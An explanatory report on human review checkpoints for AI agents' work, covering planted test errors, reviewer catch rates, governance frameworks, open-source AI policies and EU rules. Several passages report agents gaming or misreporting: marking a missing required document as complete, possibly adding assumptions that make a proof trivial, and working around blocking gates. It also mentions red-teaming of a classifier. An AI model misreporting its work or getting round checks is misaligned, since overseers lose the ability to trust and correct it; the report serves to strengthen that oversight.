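Some automated checks apply fixed rules instead of judging whether work looks right. A proof assistant, such as the program Lean, checks each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language and rejects the proof if any step does not follow logically. If an AI system writes a proof thousands of lines long and the program accepts it, nobody has to read the proof to know that its conclusion follows from the stated assumptions.

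People still have to check that the statement being proved is the one they meant. Suppose an agent writes a program to sort a list and proves that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would also meet that requirement. The statement also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

Definitions can hide a similar error. Lean's natural numbers can't be negative, so subtracting 150 from 100 gives 0. If an agent uses them to prove that a billing program returns "charges minus refunds", the proof can be correct even though a member with $100 in charges and $150 in refunds gets a balance of $0 instead of the −$50 the company wanted. The reviewer also has to check which assumptions the proof uses, because an agent could add one that makes the result trivial. Lean can list them, and the list also shows whether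 the agent left any step unproved.

A statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so this division saves a lot of reading, but a short statement can still be hard to judge. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment missed about half of the incorrect assertions, which are also short. Trying a few concrete cases can help. A reviewer who works out the balance for $100 in charges and $150 in refunds will see the error without reading the proof.

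## How can an organisation test and improve its checkpoint?

An organisation can test its checkpoint by planting known errors among the proposals and counting how many its reviewers stop. The approval rate, which the software usually records, hardly changes when reviewers miss rare errors, so it can't replace this test.

### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

Reviewers approve the sound proposals that they don't wrongly reject, plus the faulty ones that they miss. With *b* as the base rate, *f* as the false rejection rate and *c* as the catch rate, the approval rate is:

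(1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *c*)

The table uses a base rate of 0.1%.

| Catch rate | False rejection rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 3% | 96.99% |
| 100% | 3% | 96.90% |
| 13.6% | 2% | 97.99% |

Testers in Anthropic's experiment had a catch rate of 13.6%. Raising that rate to 100% would change the approval rate less than a tenth as much as reducing the share of sound proposals wrongly rejected from 3% to 2%.

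A company can't use the approval rate to tell how well a reviewer catches flawed proposals either. At this base rate, a 97% approval rate is consistent with a reviewer who catches no flawed proposals and wrongly rejects 3.0% of sound ones, and with a reviewer who catches every flawed proposal and wrongly rejects 2.9% of sound ones.

### Planting known errors

To run the direct test, someone copies a real proposal, puts an error into the copy and adds the copy to the review queue. The software has to block the copy from taking effect, whatever the reviewer decides. Afterwards the reviewer learns that it was a test, and the original proposal goes through ordinary review. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

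Suppose reviewers stop 24 of 30 planted errors, or 80%. With *p* as the share caught, *n* as the number planted and *z* = 1.96, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the 95% interval:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval here is (0.864 ± 0.157) / 1.128, or about 63% to 90%. A colleague who caught 20 of 30 could easily be just as good. Catching 240 of 300 would narrow the interval to about 75% to 84%. But if planted errors make up 1% of the queue, a test with 300 of them requires 30,000 proposals.

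The interval covers only chance. It doesn't allow for planted errors that are easier or harder to find than real ones.

The queue also needs test copies without errors, to measure the false rejection rate. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI systems on scientific papers, uses a design a company could borrow. Each paper appears in one clean copy and three altered ones, and each altered copy contains only a few errors, graded as subtle, clear or blatant. A company that reports results by grade can see whether its reviewers catch only blatant errors.

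### Silent defects and joint inconsistencies

Planted errors should include omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports that good test errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper, the test removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. In a supplier contract, the equivalent is deleting the liability clause and renumbering the rest. In code, a planted silent defect has to pass the same automated tests as real work, so whoever writes it should run those tests first.

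A second person should check each planted error before it is used to test reviewers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) audited 40 errors planted in papers and found that 33 were valid, two were not errors and five were ambiguous. If a company's test had the same mix, a reviewer who caught all 33 valid errors and approved the other seven items would appear to catch only 82.5% of errors.

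To test for joint inconsistencies, the company needs to falsify only one of the two outputs. It can take a contract it has already signed, such as the exclusive deal for cardboard boxes, and alter a new proposal to conflict with it. This keeps false documents out of the archive. The tester can vary how long ago the reviewer saw the signed contract, and whether a different reviewer handled it. The test should also include pairs that only seem to conflict, such as two growth rates that the report properly explains. The company should report these results separately from those for faults within single contracts.

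### What airports have learned

Airports have long tested their baggage screeners this way. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports the item, the system reveals that it was fictional, and the screener examines the bag again without the added image. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the principle back beyond airport screening, to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

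Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, 2025). They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items. Those who did better on the planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the images measure a real skill. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. A company's planted errors will probably also be more useful for comparing periods or methods than for estimating how many real errors get through.

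Judging individuals takes a lot of tests. In the first half-year, the airport needed 93 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between scores reflected real differences between people. If *r* is the reliability of a test, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

By this formula, 30 images would have given a reliability of about 0.43, so more than half of the variation would have been due to chance. Thirty planted errors per reviewer are therefore too few to rank staff reliably, though the company can pool the results to assess the checkpoint as a whole.

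By the last half-year, the airport needed 189 images for the same reliability, because average scores had risen and screeners had become harder to tell apart. The screeners may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images, and Buser and colleagues could not separate the two effects. They recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

Some planted images are also easy to recognise as fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. About a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for these signs instead of for weapons. A planted error in a contract could also be recognisable, for example from an odd file date or a change of writing style.

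### Keeping the test honest

One safeguard is to keep some errors out of training. When Anthropic tested its classifier with Apollo Research, a company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, Apollo shared one set of successful attacks and held back another. On the held-back set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. A company can likewise discuss some kinds of error when training reviewers and measure their catch rate on other kinds. It can also base new test errors on real ones found after approval.

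Planting errors to test reviewers makes errors more common, which can change the share that reviewers catch. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a research review, describes experiments in which people detected a smaller share of targets, and raised fewer false alarms, when 2% of images contained a target than when 50% did. If 0.1% of proposals are faulty and the company plants errors in another 1%, errors become about eleven times as common. This may make reviewers more alert to real errors, which is one reason airports use the practice. But the measured catch rate then applies only while the planting continues.

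Planted errors may also lower reviewers' opinion of the agent. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people offered an average of $0.27 to use an AI tool after seeing it make one error, and $0.21 after five. Telling reviewers which errors were planted should limit this effect, although the study did not test that.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data for other purposes. Reviewers may also work towards the score once it affects their pay. They should at least know that tests occur, as the airport's screeners did. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, includes such tests. It lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that reviewers contribute meaningfully.

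### Other signals

Very short decision times can identify people who aren't checking. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave each student eight AI suggestions for improving a piece of writing, four of them flawed. Among students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion, 31% accepted all eight. They took a median of 53 seconds, compared with 120 for the others. A long decision time is weaker evidence of care, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approvals stay constant, or that don't rise when the work gets more complex.

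The number of changes reviewers request has the same weakness as the approval rate, but their reasons for requesting changes are more useful. If reviewers record why they rejected a proposal, as the ICO recommends for overrides, an expert can later judge how many rejections were justified.

Counting errors found later avoids any doubt about whether the errors are realistic, but it gives only an upper limit on the catch rate, because some may still be undiscovered. Suppose reviewers stopped 40 faulty contracts in a year and customers later reported ten more. The catch rate is at most 40 out of 50, or 80%. If only half of the missed faults have been found, it is 40 out of 60, or 67%.

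An expert can look for missed errors by rereading a random sample of approved work. This works well when errors are common, but finding rare ones takes a very large sample. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 approved contracts only shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% are faulty.

Agreement between reviewers is not evidence of quality on its own, because two reviewers who approve everything agree perfectly. Comparing the faults that two reviewers find independently is more informative. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults in a batch, another finds 15, and 10 of these faults are the same. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 15, which suggests a catch rate of 67% and about 30 faults in total (20 / 0.67). This assumes that a fault one reviewer misses is no harder for the other to find. If both tend to overlook the same difficult faults, the true total is higher and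 both catch rates are lower.

### Fewer requests

Before adopting a remedy, a company can test it by randomly assigning proposals to the old or new procedure and planting errors in both groups. It needs about 150 planted errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the share caught from 60% to 75%. Few companies will run such a trial for every remedy, so most will have to rely partly on existing evidence.

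The argument for sending reviewers fewer requests is based partly on the capacity model, in which a tired reviewer catches less. But Yan's participants caught no more when they had fewer prompts, so the company should measure the effect instead of assuming it. Reducing requests also takes work. For example, Anthropic describes a sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all its changes together, which also makes related actions easier to compare.

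### An independent judgement first

Reviewers who record their own view before seeing the AI's answer have something to compare it with, but the answer still influences them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made an estimate from tissue images, saw the AI's estimate and then gave a final one. In a statistical model of their answers, a ten-point increase in the AI's estimate raised the final estimate by 4.4 points, and a ten-point increase in their own first estimate raised it by 5.5. The AI's estimate influenced them whether it was better or worse than their own, and its influence was stronger under time pressure.

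A randomised trial found no overall benefit from having people record their own opinion before seeing the AI's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 doctors work through difficult cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who first wrote down their own scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 percentage points better. The AI's answers also seemed to lean towards the doctors' when it received them, despite an instruction to analyse the case independently.

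This trial is only indirect evidence about checkpoints. The AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors, so following it usually helped, whereas a checkpoint matters most when the AI is wrong. For the supplier contract, the manager could do a quick version by writing down the agreed price and payment term before opening the draft. Drafting the whole contract first would remove most of the benefit of using an agent.

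An organisation can also hide the AI's answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. Hiding these answers reduced the harm from following wrong predictions but increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss a condition that is present. Whether the method is worth using depends on which mistake does more damage.

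### Evidence from outside the agent

A reviewer can catch a wrong figure more easily when they can check the original source. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts that could contain one wrong company figure, using a tool that showed one line of a financial statement at a time. It caught a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure.

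People may do worse, since five participants in the silent-defect experiment produced evidence of a defect and did not recognise it. The AI reviewer also tended to check either everything or nothing, depending on what the lookups cost. This suggests making the evidence easy to see, for example by having the software, rather than the agent, show the supplier's email next to the payment term.

### Rotation and practice without AI

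European Union rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about how performance changes over that time. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study using planted images in which performance declined after ten minutes when the workload was high.

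However, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that specialists reading mammograms mostly improved as they went on, and it cites a study of 22 baggage screeners that found only limited signs of decline. In both studies people set their own pace, as many reviewers of agent work do. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of research on shift work, also found contradictory evidence on how long people should work without a break.

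A company should therefore check how its own catch rate changes during a session before copying the 20-minute limit. Rotating reviewers has another drawback, because a new reviewer may not remember an earlier contract that conflicts with today's. Giving the same reviewer short breaks avoids this problem.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI so that their skills don't fade. This is sensible, but they cite no trial showing that it helps people catch an agent's errors. It also takes a lot of time. If reviewing a contract takes 15 minutes and drafting one takes two hours, reviewing 100 contracts takes 25 hours, while drafting ten by hand and reviewing the other 90 takes 42.5 hours. The company gets more out of the extra time if it compares the ten with the agent's versions, since each comparison is also an independent check.

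### Deliberate friction

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that make people think before they can continue, such as answering a question or giving a reason. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, about half of the 129 students in the main comparison had to write a short justification for each decision. Those students caught 59% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 35% among the others, and did not reject more of the sound ones.

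The gain took extra time, with the median time among students who didn't accept everything rising from about two minutes to about five. Many of the reasons were also shallow. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "stronger evidence", and some gave the same reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion. A person who has to justify hundreds of approvals a week would probably give shallow reasons more often, so a company should save the requirement for high-stakes decisions.

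Another experiment found no clear benefit from friction. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group identified the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. No group was significantly more accurate than the control group. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of making an accurate judgement.

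Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless recommend the questions about assumptions, because the group that answered them accepted fewer faulty plans in the unadjusted results than the group that considered changes. That comparison does not show that asking the questions is better than asking none. Participants rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful, although it did not make them significantly more accurate, so an organisation needs to count the errors reviewers catch even if it also asks which version they prefer.

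## What part does the checkpoint play in the rules of an AI-assisted project?

At a checkpoint, a person decides whether one proposal takes effect. The project's other rules define what the agent may work on, who is responsible for the result, what the reviewer should compare it with, and what the team does when a faulty proposal is approved. Without these rules, even a careful reviewer has little basis for judging a proposal.

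### What an approval leaves open

Suppose a small team maintains a billing program for sports clubs. The monthly statements leave out refunds, and a developer asks an agent to fix the error.

An agreed scope gives reviewers grounds to reject work nobody asked for. If an agent working on refunds also changes how the program rounds amounts, and the new rounding is sound, a reviewer looking for faults has no reason to object unless the agreed scope is limited to refunds. In *IACDM*, a method for developing software with AI, Moreira (2026) asks teams to write down what the system will deliberately not do, so that extra work can't be added without mention.

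Delegation rules apply before there is anything to approve. They matter most when nobody on the team could judge the result, because an approval would then mean very little. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes the Human-AI Integration Framework for teams that share work with AI. The framework rates each task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result, how much harm an error would do, and how well the AI has handled this type of task before. If an error would do serious harm and the task is vague or hard to verify, people do it without AI.

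A named owner is responsible for what happens after approval. If a club reports a wrong statement three weeks later, someone has to investigate, and if several people clicked "approve", each may think the job is someone else's. In HAIF, every AI output has an owner who is responsible for its content, even if someone else reviewed it.

Acceptance criteria give the reviewer something definite to check the work against. A criterion such as "A member who paid $100 and received $100 back has a total of $0" can expose an error that is hard to see in tidy code. Under HAIF, work is finished only when someone has validated it, recorded where it came from, confirmed its owner and checked that it works with the rest of the project. They must also have fixed any known faults or recorded them as accepted risks.

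Records help the team find related errors. If the agent misunderstood "refund" in one change, the team can use the records to find other changes it made from the same instructions. Rollback limits the harm from an error that someone has already approved. After the failure, the team can review what happened and change the rules so that similar errors are easier to catch.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

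HAIF sorts tasks into four tiers. In tier 1, a person does the work with some help from AI. In tier 2, the AI produces the work and a person reviews all of it before delivery. In tier 3, people check only a sample afterwards, and in tier 4 the AI works independently within set limits, with periodic audits. Most outputs in tiers 3 and 4 therefore have no checkpoint in the strict sense. A type of task moves up a tier only after three to eight work cycles without a critical error, but any team member can move it down immediately.

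Moreira's method divides a project into eight phases, from understanding the problem to a final review. The operator, who directs the work, decides whether the project passes most of the gates between phases, while compilers and tests check the code. Software outside the AI model controls the move to the next phase, so the agent can only request it.

In early versions, this software only checked whether the agent had marked each requirement as met. Moreira found that one required document was almost always missing, even though agents had marked it as complete. The software now stops until the file exists, and it counts the tests as passed only if a separate process observed them passing. It still cannot assess the document's quality.

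*A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) describes a workflow for writing architecture documents, which explain how the parts of a software system fit together and why. An agent writes the draft and must mark missing information instead of inventing it. An automated check blocks names that do not match a shared catalogue of the system's parts.

Two people then have to sign. The architect responsible for the document checks the diagrams and the reasons for each decision. The chief architect or system owner checks that the document fits the wider system, and can therefore catch a conflict with another document that the first architect has never read.

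The fourth framework leaves most decisions to software. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) covers analysts who use AI to write database queries to investigate possible attacks. The queries only read data, but they can still expose sensitive information or run up large costs. A software broker checks each query against the analyst's permissions, the approved data sources, and limits on time range and number of rows. It then approves, changes, rejects or escalates the query, and a person must approve sensitive searches.

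A review board separately decides whether the whole system may move from a trial to live use. It looks at audit logs, costs and staff training, among other things, and blocks the move if the team cannot roll the system back.

| Framework | Who decides | On what evidence | After a rejection | Evidence of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAIF | A human reviewer in tier 2 | The specification and a checklist for the type of work | Someone fixes the fault or records it as an accepted risk, and serious errors bring closer review | None, only an invented example |
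| IACDM | The operator, with automated checks on code | Required documents, scores and observed test runs | The agent receives the reasons and tries again | A test of one component, with no comparison group |
| A-SAW | Two architects | The draft, the catalogue of names and the automated check | The draft stays out of the main version while the reviewers request changes | Scores for unreviewed drafts, and 13 interviews |
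| Query broker | Software, with a person for sensitive searches | Permissions, data sources and limits on the query | The query does not run, and the team can use the recorded reason to revise the request or the rules | None from live use |

### How far the evidence goes

Klatt and colleagues have the most data, but little of it concerns the two signatures. When they had an agent regenerate 13 existing documents, the median quality score rose from 67% to 89%. Across all 45 documents they scored, quality varied much less among the agent's versions than among the human-written ones.

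No person had corrected these drafts, so the scores measured the agent, the templates and the catalogue, but not the human review. The scorer was an AI model from the same family as the one that produced most of the drafts, and it could see which documents an agent had written. The scores also did not measure whether the recorded design was right.

In the interviews, thirteen practitioners each spent about half an hour generating a document and checking it. Nine found or suspected at least one error, and in one case the agent had described the wrong component. The other four lacked both knowledge of the feature and time for review. Eleven of the thirteen would not accept an unreviewed document, but one warned that people sometimes skip the review because the document looks professional.

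One participant felt no ownership of the document because "I just clicked and asked the question". A signature from that person would identify someone to contact later but would not show that they had judged the content. The practitioners said drafting now took minutes instead of days or weeks, but one estimated that reading, understanding and correcting a draft would take at least a day. A project that plans only for drafting will leave its reviewers too little time. HAIF sets aside 30% to 60% of the effort on a tier 2 task for validation, though Bara offers such figures as estimates that still need testing.

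Moreira tested whether criticising a design from 19 perspectives, such as security and performance, reveals different defects. In 12 projects, each perspective revealed at least one defect that no other did. This supports using several perspectives, but Moreira acknowledges that nobody knows whether the method reduces errors in the finished software, because no project ran without it.

In four of the same projects, strict gates blocked work that had passed its tests because the software could not read the results. The agents worked around the block and disclosed this. Moreira concludes that a gate that refuses finished work needs to report what it detected, so that people can tell a justified refusal from a malfunction.

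Bara illustrates HAIF with an invented two-week project. A reviewer catches code that passes its tests but breaks a business rule in the specification. A faulty automated test goes unnoticed because it was not in the sample, and a developer admits to adding a file that nobody had reviewed. The team responds to the faulty test by raising the sampling rate from 15% to 25%. At that rate, any single faulty test still has a 75% chance of being left out of the sample.

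The example also suggests that teams will find the delegation rules hard to apply. According to the closest rows in Bara's decision table, a person should have written the user documentation with AI assistance, and AI should not have been used on a script that moved live data. The imaginary team allowed AI one tier more freedom on each task. The documentation then needed major revision.

HAIF also fits some work poorly. If a consultant develops a strategy over 40 exchanges with an AI system, there is no single output to approve. Bara suggests that the consultant stop every 25 to 30 minutes and explain the decisions so far in their own words, without AI. This could reveal that the consultant has been following the system's suggestions without understanding them, but it is an untested stopgap.

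De La Cruz and colleagues set targets that their broker should meet before a trial with real analysts. At least 95% of queries should match the database's structure, every query should have a time limit, and the broker should block every unsafe request planted as a test. They report no results against these targets and say their study does not demonstrate benefits in live operations.

### What open-source projects ask of contributors

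Large open-source projects receive work from people they have not hired and cannot supervise, so their rules start with the contributor. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, allows contributors to use any AI tool. Its policy requires them to read and review everything the tool wrote before asking anyone else in the project to look at it. The contributor counts as the author, is fully accountable for the work, and should be able to answer questions about it. The same rules cover design proposals, bug reports and comments.

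Contributors must also label work that contains a substantial amount of AI-generated material. The label is meant to help reviewers, not to track which parts of LLVM a tool wrote.

The policy bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, including review tools that post comments nobody has checked. It makes one exception, for a bot that maintains certain build files. While the policy was still a draft, Kant (2025) pointed out in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* that QEMU, another open-source project, has a much stricter AI policy but also allows exceptions.

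The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has similar rules. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces them to a 2025 meeting at which maintainers agreed that a person must be accountable for every patch. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the person who submits a patch to review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it. Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to submit the code. Unlike LLVM, the kernel document does not separately require contributors to be able to answer questions, but it is hard to take responsibility for code one does not understand.

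Linux kernel developers have disagreed about disclosing AI use. They used to ask for an "Assisted-by" line that named the AI model. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, argued that naming the model gave AI companies free advertising and reviewers little information, and had the line shortened to "Assisted-by: LLM". When someone proposed dropping the line, the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman objected in the Linux kernel mailing list's *Documentation* thread that it was already useful for many patches. When asked about enforcement, a participant in the list's *coding-assistants* thread replied that people can deny using AI and nobody can prove otherwise.

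*Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported in October that the kernel had dropped its AI tag requirement. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, according to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), but contributors can now explain this in the message accompanying the patch instead of in the permanent record.

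LPAR, a critical blog, objects that when serious defects appear later, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused them. That is a loss for a project that wants to learn from its failures, though a record that depends on voluntary disclosure would have had gaps anyway. The message works just as well for the reviewer, who needs the information only while reading the patch.

### Why the contributor has to review first

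An agent can write in a few minutes what takes a maintainer an hour to check. LLVM calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing and merging it takes more effort than it is worth to the project. According to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the project adopted its policy because nuisance contributions made with AI had increased during 2025. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also describes reviewers' and maintainers' time as scarce.

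Suppose a project receives 100 contributions a week and maintainers spend half an hour on each, or 50 hours. If each contributor first reviews their own work for half an hour and 60 decide not to submit it, the maintainers need only 20 hours. The total time rises from 50 hours to 70, but the 100 contributors share 50 of those hours. These figures are invented, and maintainers save time only if contributors withdraw weak work.

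The contributor also knows what they asked the agent to do, so they are well placed to notice if it did something else. Agarwal and colleagues found that often nobody else looks at the code.

Maintainers can't see whether a contributor has read the work, but they can ask about it. If a contribution seems to break LLVM's rules, the maintainer posts a standard reply asking why it is worth reviewing. If the contributor doesn't improve it enough, moderators can lock the discussion. Neither the LLVM project nor the kernel project reports whether its rules have reduced how many defects reach users.

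The rules have not kept AI-written code out. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, credited AI-written fixes with most of the progress in the latest version, according to Tom's Hardware (*Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*).

### One change from task to release

Suppose the billing program is open source and its team combines the kernel's procedure for fixing bugs with LLVM's rules for contributors and HAIF's record of delegated tasks. The team describes the task: "Monthly statements must subtract refunds. A member who paid $100 and received $100 back has a total of $0. Change nothing else." The result is easy to verify, agents have done similar work well, and an error would do moderate harm. The task would fall in HAIF's tier 2, so a person has to review all of the work. A contributor agrees to be the task's owner.

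The kernel's rules require an AI assistant to try to demonstrate any nontrivial bug, because many unverified reports are wrong. The agent confirms the refund bug by writing a short program that produces a total of $100 instead of $0. It also suspects a bug in how discounts work, but drops that claim when its second program gives the right answer.

The agent then writes a fix and runs the first program again. Under the kernel's procedure, it also has to say what it could not test, in this case refunds from one outside payment company. It must not send anything itself.

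The contributor reads the change and finds that the agent also altered the rounding. They remove that part, write a description in their own words and disclose that they used AI. The maintainer then asks why the change adds a new function when the program already has one that subtracts refunds. A contributor who had not read the code would struggle to answer, but this one has read it and replaces the new function with the existing one.

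After the maintainer approves the change, automated tests run on the combined program and fail because another change, merged that morning, altered the format in which the program stores refunds. The contributor fixes the problem, and the maintainer approves the new version. Before release, the team confirms that it can return to the previous version and that someone has tested refunds from the outside payment company.

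| Gate | What it stopped | What it could not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Task definition and delegation | Delivery without full review | A gap in the definition itself |
| Demonstration of the bug | A false report about discounts | A wrong idea of what the total should be |
| Contributor's review | The change to rounding | Duplication of code the contributor didn't know about |
| Maintainer's review | The duplicate function | A conflict with a change the maintainer hadn't seen |
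| Combined tests | The conflict over the storage format | An error that no test covers |
| Release check | A release with no way back | An error nobody knows about |

In April, a club complains about how a refund was recorded. A member paid in February and received a refund in March, which the program subtracted from the March statement, but the club's rules require a corrected statement for February. The task definition did not specify which month a refund belongs to, so everyone who compared the change with the definition was right to approve it. Moreira describes a similar limit when an AI model explains a task back to the operator, because the explanation cannot reveal a misunderstanding that the operator shares.

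The owner restores the previous version of the program, which stops the new error but brings back the old one until someone writes a better fix. Rollback cannot recall the March statements that the clubs have already emailed to members, but the release record shows which statements the faulty version produced, so the clubs can send corrections.

In the review afterwards, the team adds the missing rule to the acceptance criteria, along with a test for refunds that arrive in a later month. Its record of delegated tasks shows that an agent also used the same task definition to change the annual summary, so the owner checks how the summary handles a December payment refunded in January.

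## What do laws and public standards require, and who answers for a missed error?

As of December 2026, the main legal rules on human review concern decisions about people, and none sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The most detailed, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart already apply, and under both, a decision falls into a different legal category if a person takes a meaningful part in it.

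The purchasing manager's contract with the packaging supplier almost certainly falls outside all three, because it is not a decision about an individual and buying boxes is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. A checkpoint there is therefore voluntary, but the company is still responsible for what it sends.

### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops the system, from the deployer, who uses it. The European Commission publishes the current text as *Article 14*.

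Paragraph 1 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Paragraph 2 requires this oversight to aim at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse. That aim does not cover an error that only costs the deployer money.

Under paragraph 3, the measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

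Paragraph 4 lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the table are invented and concern a tool that ranks job applicants.

| The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the tool reads foreign qualifications badly |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that a low rank can colour the reading of a good CV |
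| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 80 is not an 80% chance of success |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview someone the tool ranked last |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt the ranking when it starts rejecting everyone from one school |

Nothing in this list requires a checkpoint, since a person on the loop could do all of it, and for many systems that could be enough. The clause on automation bias is also weak, because knowing about a danger does not reliably make reviewers careful.

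Paragraph 5 does create a checkpoint for systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The second check may add little if both people compare the same blurred photographs.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do particular harm in these areas.

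Article 26 gives deployers their own duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It is still unclear how to establish that this oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that it is hard to define clear standards for effective oversight or for whether an overseer recognises automation bias, and that tests of compliance are likely to be complex. Planted errors would be one such test, but Article 14 does not mention them.

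### When Article 14 starts to apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed most high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August 2026. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that assess compliance. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 14.

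Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool bought in 2026 without Article 14 ever applying to it. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

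### How a person changes the category of a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out its three conditions: there must be a decision, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The regulation gives the refusal of an online credit application as one example.

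If all three conditions hold, the company may take the decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

If a person takes a real part in a decision, it is no longer solely automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. Companies therefore have an incentive to add a reviewer who does very little. European regulators anticipated this in their 2017 guidelines, which require human involvement to be meaningful rather than token. If a loan officer confirms every refusal within seconds, the refusals still count as solely automated decisions.

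The point at which a person enters the process also matters. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank receiving it "draws strongly" on it. Adding an employee at the end of the process does not help much if the score has in effect already determined the outcome.

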